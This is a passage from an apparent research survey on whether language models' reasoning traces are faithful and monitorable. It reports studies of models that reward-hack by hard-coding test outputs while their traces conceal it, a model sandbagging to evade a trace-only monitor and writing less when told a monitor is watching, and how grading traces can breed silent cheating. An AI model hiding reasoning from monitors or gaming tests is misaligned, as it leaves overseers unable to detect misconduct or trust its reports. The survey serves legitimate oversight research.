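The number's appearance is weak evidence of disclosure, because a trace that includes its own answer will contain the guess whenever the answer and the guess match. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the guess in the prompt or in the trace and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary RL, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, changing the trace had about as large an effect as changing the prompt, or a larger one.

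In a second experiment, RL trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights to repair faulty programs, rewarding them for passing visible tests. The models learned to pass by listing the test inputs and their expected outputs in the program. The smaller model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary RL, its traces discussed general debugging and almost never revealed this trick. CoT Gradient made the traces reveal the trick much more often but did not stop the model from using it.

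The improvement in disclosure partly carried over to a hint not used in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics and then tested it with wrong hints. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary RL had similar accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Explicit acknowledgements of the hints became less common during ordinary RL but stayed stable with CoT Gradient. Disclosure may therefore improve without making the model harder to mislead.

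### Removing a step from the weights

A model keeps the knowledge behind a reasoning step even when the step is deleted from its trace, so Tutek and colleagues tried to remove each step's content from the weights in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They trained the model to give the step's main words a lower probability, then asked the question again without a trace. They took a changed answer as evidence that the model had used the step's content internally.

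In the multiplication example, the researcher would try to remove the model's knowledge that 7 × 6 = 42 and then ask for 7 × 26 without written steps. A changed answer would suggest that the written step matched knowledge the model also uses when it writes no steps. It would not show whether the model uses the written 42 when it has a trace.

Unlearning can also change an answer by damaging something other than the targeted reasoning step. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two controls, in which the model unlearned either an irrelevant sentence of similar length or the original step with its words in random order. The table shows the share of questions for which unlearning changed the answer at least once, averaged over four datasets.

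| Llama model | Original step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| 8 billion weights | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70 billion weights | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

For the 8-billion-weight model, an irrelevant sentence changed the answer on 22.1% of questions, so the original 36.3% greatly exaggerates the effect of the step's content. The measure counts a question if any unlearned copy of the model gives a different answer. Five steps with five rounds of unlearning each produce 25 copies. If every copy had an independent 1% chance of changing its answer for an unrelated reason, at least one would do so 22% of the time. Longer traces create more chances for such a change, and all three scores tended to rise with the number of steps.

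The original step still had a larger effect than the controls in the two smaller models, which suggests that some of the written content matched knowledge those models used. For the largest model, the difference was only about 2 points. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more ways to reach an answer. But they used the 8-billion-weight model's learning rates for the 70-billion-weight model, so the unlearning may also have worked less well on the larger model.

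Subtracting a control score does not measure faithfulness exactly either, because a model may infer the original sentence from its shuffled words, and some irrelevant sentences may disturb the weights more than others. The controls mainly show that a changed answer after unlearning is weak evidence by itself.

### Text that helps the model remember

A reasoning trace can improve an answer even when it contains no derivation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. They gave three models up to 100 attempts per question, both with reasoning switched on and with it off. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, in some cases nearly doubling it, so it helped the models recall facts they otherwise almost never produced.

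Some of the benefit of reasoning came from having more tokens. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with repetitions of "Let me think." until it was as long as the original. On one set of questions, the model then answered 26.2% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 20.6% when reasoning was off. A single "Let me think." helped less than full-length filler, which suggests the model used the extra tokens for computation. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and none of the filler traces fully matched ordinary reasoning over repeated attempts.

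The facts in the trace also helped. The researchers extracted them, removed those that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. This restored most of the improvement and worked considerably better than filler of a similar length. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly after reading a list of the first nine. The list helped the model recall the name, even though the name could not be deduced from it.

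Truncation and corruption tests are both hard to interpret. Removing a trace can make an answer worse because the model has less room for computation, even if it never used the words. Changing a fact in the trace can alter the answer by triggering different associations, even if the trace did not serve as an argument. Filler of the same length is therefore a useful control for isolating the effect of the content.

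False facts in a reasoning trace can make the final answer more likely to be wrong. On one set of questions, Gemini answered correctly after 71.1% of traces whose facts were all correct, but after only 32.2% of traces with at least one false fact. Question difficulty probably explains some of this difference, since a model is more likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong on a hard question. But a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

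RL can improve recall without making the reasoning look better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, with some variation in wording allowed. The traces became slightly longer, but Ma and Hewitt could not identify a consistent improvement in the reasoning. When the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it had often just stated the right answer earlier in the trace. They suggest that text can help recall without being deductive or easy for people to interpret.

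### When a task needs a trace

Models differ in how often they need a trace, so the choice of task affects every test that changes or removes the trace. Ma and Hewitt found that forcing an empty trace on a set of mathematics problems reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 25.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.8% to 71.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Think. A small model distilled from R1 did about equally well with or without a trace, though it may have written its reasoning in the answer instead. A researcher who removes only the marked trace should check whether the model has done this.

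Individual steps also tend to matter more in harder problems. Du and colleagues found at least one important step in almost all responses to AIME problems, but less often in responses to easier school mathematics. This fits Nwadike and colleagues' argument that written steps are most useful when the number and choice of steps depend on earlier results. They also point out that a model trained on thousands of similar problems may solve a new one through familiar patterns. One model may therefore need a written trace for a task that another can solve without one.

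When a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the trace has to contain the intermediate results that lead to the answer, so it is harder to replace with an unrelated story. A test on easy multiple-choice questions may therefore underestimate how much the model uses its traces on difficult problems. But difficulty is less of a safeguard against misleading traces when the prompt contains a shortcut. The faulty programs were hard to repair, but the models could use the visible tests to earn the reward without repairing the programs, and after ordinary RL the traces usually concealed this shortcut.

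## Measurements of internal activity while a model reasons

Researchers who run a model themselves can record its activations at every token of a reasoning trace to check whether the model has an answer before the text gives it. Older tools were poorly suited to this. For example, the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 explain how a model produces a single token, while a trace may contain thousands.

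### Finding the answer before the trace states it

The most detailed comparison of traces with activations comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond tend to need several steps. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

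- An attention probe reads all the activations so far. It learns which tokens to weight most heavily and gives a probability for each option.
- Forced answering cuts the trace short and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A text reader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the written trace. It names the option the model has settled on, or answers "N/A" if the text does not indicate one.

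On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the text reader became as accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one trace, R1 writes that it needs to recall what "New World Order" meant and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stays above 90%. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

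The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the text reader's and the probe's accuracies rose over a trace. If the text reader's accuracy rose from 25% to 95% and the probe's from 75% to 95%, the difference would be 0.5. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker. A difference near zero doesn't mean that the trace revealed everything the probe could read, because the probe's accuracy could be higher throughout by a constant amount.

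On easy questions, the gap between the probe and the text reader concerns what the trace disclosed, because the text reader was meant to report which answer the model had committed to, not to solve the question. A reader who knew the answer might have predicted R1's choice as early as the probe did.

Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. In a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. This agrees with the text-based tests, in which models depend more on their traces when a task is hard for them.

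### Backtracking and changes of mind

A model that is only performing its reasoning might also pretend to have second thoughts, so Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Such steps made up about 2.0% of all steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Second thoughts were more common when the model seemed uncertain, which suggests that many were genuine. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts is too strong, since their rate in the confident traces was still nearly half the rate in the others.

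The timing was less clear. The researchers looked for a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading option within ten steps of a second thought. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the second thoughts tended to come before the shift. Other window sizes and thresholds gave different patterns. A backtracking step is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but it doesn't show when the answer changed.

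### Stopping the trace early

A probe that can read the answer could also let the model skip the rest of the trace. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how confident the probe must be before the model stops. In the detailed results for R1, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. A model that scores 90% would therefore lose 2.7 points, on questions where the rest of the trace would have helped.

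This method takes the probe's choice among four options as the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, extended the idea to open-ended problems. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, made the model answer at that point, and recorded its confidence. They kept only traces that had clearly helped, discarding any problem the model could solve without one.

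The confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the trace in that model, but after only 13 to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. A probe trained to recognise the later stage saved up to 55% of the tokens by stopping the reasoning early, with little loss of accuracy. On tests it had not been trained on, however, it stopped too early in up to 21% of traces, depending on the model and the test.

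Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The selection of traces may explain part of this difference, because Scalena and colleagues had removed problems that a model can solve without a trace. These are the problems on which an answer should be readable from the start.

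They describe the steps after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 72% and 27%. The earlier steps clearly mattered more, but changing half the numbers after the boundary still altered 28% of the answers, which is a substantial effect for steps described as epiphenomenal.

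The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because a model could still rely on the intact beginning when the ending was corrupted, but had no ending in which to correct a corrupted beginning.

### Why a readable answer may not be settled

Researchers can locate the commitment boundary only once they know the final answer. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often favoured a different answer fairly confidently, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it.

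*Reasoning Theater* contains a similar case. R1 had to give the output of a Python 3 print statement, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the option that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option. The later reasoning was useful even though the probe had been able to read an answer long before.

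The answer a model favours while reasoning can be less stable than a probe's reading suggests. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked both in models that write out arithmetic. Probes could read the carried digits at the corresponding points of the trace, though they lost some accuracy inside it. The answer the model favoured changed considerably along the way and usually became stably correct only near the end.

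### Reading the next word instead of the decision

A model often names several candidates in its reasoning trace before choosing one. Just before it names a candidate, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe could detect this information, and the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model has made a decision.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They trained two probes on the same activations, taken just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the next name and the other predicted the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing.

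The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was at chance (18.2%). It reached 85.7% one token before the mention and fell to 38.9% two tokens afterwards. A researcher who tested only the token before the mention might have concluded that the model had settled on an answer.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, an attention probe that read the whole trace so far predicted the final answer much better than the next option the trace would mention. It beat its baseline by 40 points even before the trace had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was not just solving the questions. Han and colleagues changed the model,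 task, positions and type of probe together, so they cannot say which change reversed the result.

They tried to separate the causes by applying the attention probe to the puzzles, but it did not learn to predict the next name, although the simpler probe had read that name easily from Qwen3.5-4B. A probe's failure to train is therefore not evidence that the information is missing.

To check whether a low score was informative, the researchers also added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the simpler probe's accuracy from about 22% to 32%. This shows that the probe can detect that particular signal, but the model could still represent its answer in some other form.

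### Answers that exist before the trace

A probe can also run before the trace begins, when the text contains no candidate answers that could affect its result. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion weights and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They averaged the pre-trace activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". They then scored new questions by how similar their activations were to this difference.

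A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC was above 0.98 for all five models on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task on which written reasoning improved accuracy most, so the internal measurement and the text-based test agree here.

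On anachronisms, the probe result suggests that the model doesn't use the trace to reach its answer. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis rarely changed the answer, as one would expect if the model already had the answer. But replacing it with a trace that contained a mistake changed more than half of the answers in every model, which suggests that the model does follow the trace.

A model may have an answer ready and still give it up when the text in front of it supports another, so "pre-committed", the term Cox and colleagues use, is too strong for these answers. The corruption tests are similarly limited, since a model that follows a false trace may not have needed the true one to reach its answer.

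The researchers used the probe's direction as a steering vector to test whether it affects the answer. The vector changed more answers than random directions of the same size. The traces sometimes changed to fit the new answer, for instance by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player, and sometimes stated true premises but drew the wrong conclusion.

This shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not that the activations before the trace normally determine it. The steering continued at every token after the prompt, so it could have acted on the trace or directly on the final choice. Strong random steering also changed up to about half of the answers, the rate expected if the model were just guessing between yes and no. In a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested separately, either kind of steering changed few answers.

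*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in reasoning models on a different choice, whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. After steering, the trace often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

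### Computing over meaningless tokens

The clearest cases of reasoning that a reader cannot see involve no written steps. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), the model receives a question followed by a row of dots or a counting sequence, then has to answer at once. One question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80 without writing either number down.

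The researchers used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models without RL for written reasoning. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given one | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that must be recalled | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

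Filler made of dots, numbers or letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet seen the question. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, also improved with filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, and it could write the filler itself.

Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler in 2023, so models not specially trained to use it seem to have gained the ability only recently. Brauer and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

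A model that can solve short reasoning chains with filler tokens, such as dots, in place of written steps may still need written steps for long chains. Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but they don't carry partial results back to the first layer, so the network's fixed depth still limits how many operations it can perform in sequence.

### Recovering the hidden steps

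Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate results in the activations using the logit lens, which reads a token prediction from each layer. On the two-number task, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. The failure was therefore in the addition rather than the recall, which could not be determined from the dots alone.

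To test whether the model used these values, the researchers ran it on pairs of questions with the same given number but different facts to recall. They copied the stored values that later tokens read from the filler positions in the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The filler therefore influences the answer but usually does not determine it alone.

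An auditor would not know which values to look for, so the researchers collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler in each example and asked another language model, acting as a judge, what the first model had been working out. When the first model's answer was correct, the best judge recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of cases.

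Some of the judge's success came from inference. If the list contains "tungsten", a judge can supply its atomic number, 74, from its own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correctly in 39% of DeepSeek V3's cases and 28% of Kimi K2's. Such inference could be useful in an audit, but it means the higher figures reflect more than what the lens found.

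When DeepSeek V3 wrote its steps out, the same lens instead showed each intermediate result just before the model wrote it. This fits the re-test of Kudo and colleagues' probes, which mostly found partial results inside the trace rather than before it. Brauer and colleagues compared the two patterns by eye on one task, so they don't claim the underlying algorithms differ.

### Swapping features between prompts

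Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another, and it can also target the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched such features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school mathematics problems. They took features from a run where three worked solutions preceded the problem, inserted them into a run with the problem alone, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

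In the larger model, the swaps raised the probability. In one setting, swapping just two features raised it by more than 3.2 on the log scale, or about 25-fold. But that could be a rise from 0.001% to 0.025%, which would not change the model's answer. In the smaller model, the swaps did not reliably help and often did harm.

In the random control, features picked at random in Pythia-2.8B often helped more than the ones that differed most between the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features, but a poor method of ranking features could also explain the result. In either case, the features with the largest differences are not a reliable guide to what matters. This is consistent with the falsification tests by Ma, Liang and colleagues, in which supposed reasoning features mostly responded to wording.

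The study tested less than its title suggests. It took activations from layer 2 at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The two prompts also differed in length and in whether they contained examples, so the swapped features may reflect the presence of worked solutions instead of reasoning. The experiment shows that a prompt with worked steps puts a model into a different internal state, but it cannot show whether a written trace is faithful.

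Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Layer Activation Dynamic of CoT via Knowledge Probe*, studied how information moves through a reasoning trace. They had four models list keywords, state a theorem and then calculate, and they blocked attention between chosen tokens to see which routes the information took. The content of the theorem appeared in the middle and later layers. During the calculation, the first number to go into the formula came mainly through the final token, while later numbers depended more on other tokens. These results describe traces with a fixed layout, but the researchers saw similar trends in free-form traces.

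### Representations that a model can put into words

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Here, a representation is verbalizable if it makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. A global workspace, an idea from theories of the mind, is a shared store whose contents are available to many processes at once.

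The lens estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the last layer, at the current token and at all later ones:

J(ℓ) = average of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t,

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the last layer. The average runs over ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words that the activation promotes. Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which researchers can use to intervene.

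Averaging introduces errors. For example, a unit that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones has a rate of change of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. If it is on half of the time, the lens uses 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. These errors may partly cancel across many units, but the result is still an approximation of the model and needs to be checked for each use.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the J-lens as useful for studying multi-step reasoning and planning, but notes that it reads single tokens and works best in a certain range of layers. An intention that no single word expresses could be hard to find. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) concluded from a mathematical analysis that the lens mainly picks up a few concepts the model is likely to express soon. This raises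 the same problem as the probes of Han and colleagues, since a word that appears in the lens may be the candidate the model will mention next rather than the one it will choose.

Brauer and colleagues also applied a J-lens to DeepSeek V3's filler tokens. For both recalled numbers and their sum, it identified the same layer and position as the logit lens, with accuracy within 2 points. But two lenses that rely on the same output vocabulary can miss the same things, so the transplants are stronger evidence that the values mattered.

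### Detecting unfaithful traces

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to build a faithfulness detector called VERITAS. They took pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and computed the average difference in activations at each layer and each fifth of the trace. They then found the words whose J-lens directions best matched these differences. For a new trace, the inputs to a simple classifier are how strongly the activations match those words, where they match, and how the match changes over the trace.

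The labels came from two sources. In every BonaFide trace, the model follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and the trace is labeled faithful if it includes an acknowledgment that the model relied on the hint. For the other four datasets, which come from FaithCoT-Bench, expert annotators judged each trace over several rounds and agreed closely with one another.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces. Guessing gives 50%. The ordinary probe reads the activations at the last token of the trace.

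| Dataset | Faithful / unfaithful traces | Ordinary probe, Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 127 / 889 | 81.9% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 273 / 81 | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 273 / 127 | 56.1% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 280 / 109 | 55.9% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 96 / 65 | 51.7% | 64.1% | 62.1% |

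VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen and 73.7% with Llama, about 10 points above the ordinary probe. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues report the best-scoring combination of features. Even with its good result on BonaFide, the detector would make many errors in practice. If it were right on 85% of each group, it would pass about 108 of the 127 faithful traces and 133 of the 889 unfaithful ones, so most of the traces it passed would be unfaithful.

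When trained on one FaithCoT-Bench dataset and applied unchanged to another, the detector kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy. This figure overstates how well it transferred, because guessing alone scores 50%. A fall from 72% to 64% removes more than a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

A more basic problem is that the activations the detector reads usually come from a model that didn't write the trace. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's activations. Except for traces that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself, these activations cannot reveal what the writer computed but left out of the text. VERITAS is therefore closer to a text-based judge that uses a reader model's activations than to a measurement of hidden computation.

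A label that records whether a trace acknowledges a hint depends on the trace's wording, so a capable reader should be able to assign it without any lens. The two language models used as judges scored only 58.1% and 42.5% on BonaFide, but they had 7 and 8 billion weights, and stronger judges might do much better. The expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench are also judgements, and annotators can agree without having identified how the model reached its answer.

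A stricter test would use pairs of traces with nearly identical wording, where a hint had changed the answer in only one of them, and record the activations of the model that wrote them. The text alone would provide almost no basis for telling the two traces apart. If a detector using the activations could still distinguish them, on new questions and new kinds of hint, it would be detecting information that is missing from the text.

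## Reports on deployed frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have raw traces that most outsiders never see, and they use them to supervise the models. A second model, the monitor, reads the traces and flags signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a monitor that read traces and actions during RL on programming tasks. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests meant to check the code.

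In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The main figures come from a set of tests introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model performs a task, the monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI compares the monitor's answer with a grader's label. There are three kinds of test:

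- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests ask which steps the model took on a problem that has only a few valid solutions.
- Outcome-property tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

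OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading traces can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The company runs each test with a monitor that sees only the trace, one that sees only the actions and final output, and one that sees everything. Since the paper, it has added results for several older models and promised to keep reporting such results as long as traces remain important to its safety strategy.

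### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol at different trace lengths. The trace-only monitor and the monitor that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. The action-only monitor did better on Astra.

Most of the drop in the trace-only score came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. On three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length.

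For someone monitoring Astra at medium effort, the larger gap is the relevant one, because they get the short traces. The matched comparison is better evidence about the cause, and it suggests that longer reasoning would recover some of the loss but use more computation.

Two tests showed a gap even for long traces. In one, health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers. The trace justified those answers on grounds that looked independent of the opinion, as in the academic hint tests. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Young found the reverse pattern in open-weight models, whose traces mentioned hints far more often than their answers did, so a monitor that reads only the trace or only the answer can miss a good deal.

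The better action-only score is partly misleading. In a test where the models had to leak confidential figures without being noticed, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully. In two other tests, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and in one of those mainly from two cases the monitor missed.

Sol was also the monitor in these tests. It may follow traces in its own style more easily, which would lower Astra's score even if Astra's traces contained as much information. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated monitor would help rule this out.

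### Tests that give the model a reason to hide

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also measured abilities that could make monitoring less reliable.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about the trace's form or content (traces of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
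| Followed such an instruction (AISI's own test) | 48% | 93% | AISI |
| Time horizon on mathematics problems without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | AISI |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a trace-only monitor, when the model was told to avoid detection | nearly 100% | below 11% | OpenAI |

The first two rows report controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning trace on request, for instance by writing only in lowercase. A model with this ability could leave out something incriminating, but the tests don't show that it would do so unprompted. Sol's two scores, 16.1% and 48%, show how much the result depends on the test.

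The third row gives the human working time for problems that the model solves half the time without writing any steps. AISI warns that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate its figure. AISI had limited time, did not complete tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

For the last row, OpenAI told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge. It concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. This weakness is not entirely new, because the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate wrong answers from either model.

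Astra sometimes became harder to monitor even when it was not told to hide. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, the monitor that read only its trace caught every successful attack. When the prompt also mentioned that a monitor was reading the trace, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

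OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In one experiment, Astra had to solve a secret mathematics problem during a programming job, and OpenAI chose problems that Astra can't solve without a reasoning trace. The monitor with access to everything always detected this, but it was checking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and monitors in ordinary use rarely have such a specific target.

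### Possible causes of the decline

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces did not cause the rise in controllability, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture do not explain it. Controllability rose along with Astra's ability to work without a trace. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

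The commentary says greater capability explains much of the decline but probably not all of it. The drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest, and Astra's controllability rose during RL, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that RL reduces controllability. These are reasons to look for another cause, but they don't show what it is.

OpenAI's Astra model may be a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Looping lets a model do more computation without generating more text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses this design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

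*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models with 4, 6 and 8 loops. Average monitorability in the standard setting hardly changed, at 74.7%, 74.1% and 74.8% for the larger model, but the score rose from 57% to 71% on health questions and fell from 65% to 51% on science questions. Every model in the comparison was looped, so the results don't show what happens when a developer adds loops to an ordinary model.

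### When a grader sees the trace

Training can make a trace less informative without making the model behave better. Suppose a model in RL makes 16 attempts at a programming task that it cannot solve without cheating. In 8 attempts it cheats the tests and the trace mentions the cheating, in 2 it cheats and the trace does not mention it, and in 6 it fails without cheating. If the grader sees only the test results, it rewards all 10 cheating attempts. DeepSeek's scoring rule then gives each of them about +0.77 and each of the other 6 about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces cheating, mostly in the form that a monitor can detect by reading the trace.

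Suppose the grader also reads the trace and gives no reward for admitted cheating. Only the 2 silent attempts earn a reward, and they score about +2.65, while the other 14 score about −0.38. Training then makes admissions rarer and silent cheating more common. If the model could sometimes solve the task honestly, those attempts would earn a reward too, and the penalty might reduce cheating as intended. The developer could not tell from the traces alone whether the model was cheating less or just no longer admitting it.

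For this reason, OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on traces and to keep them away from graders during RL. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed traces to graders.

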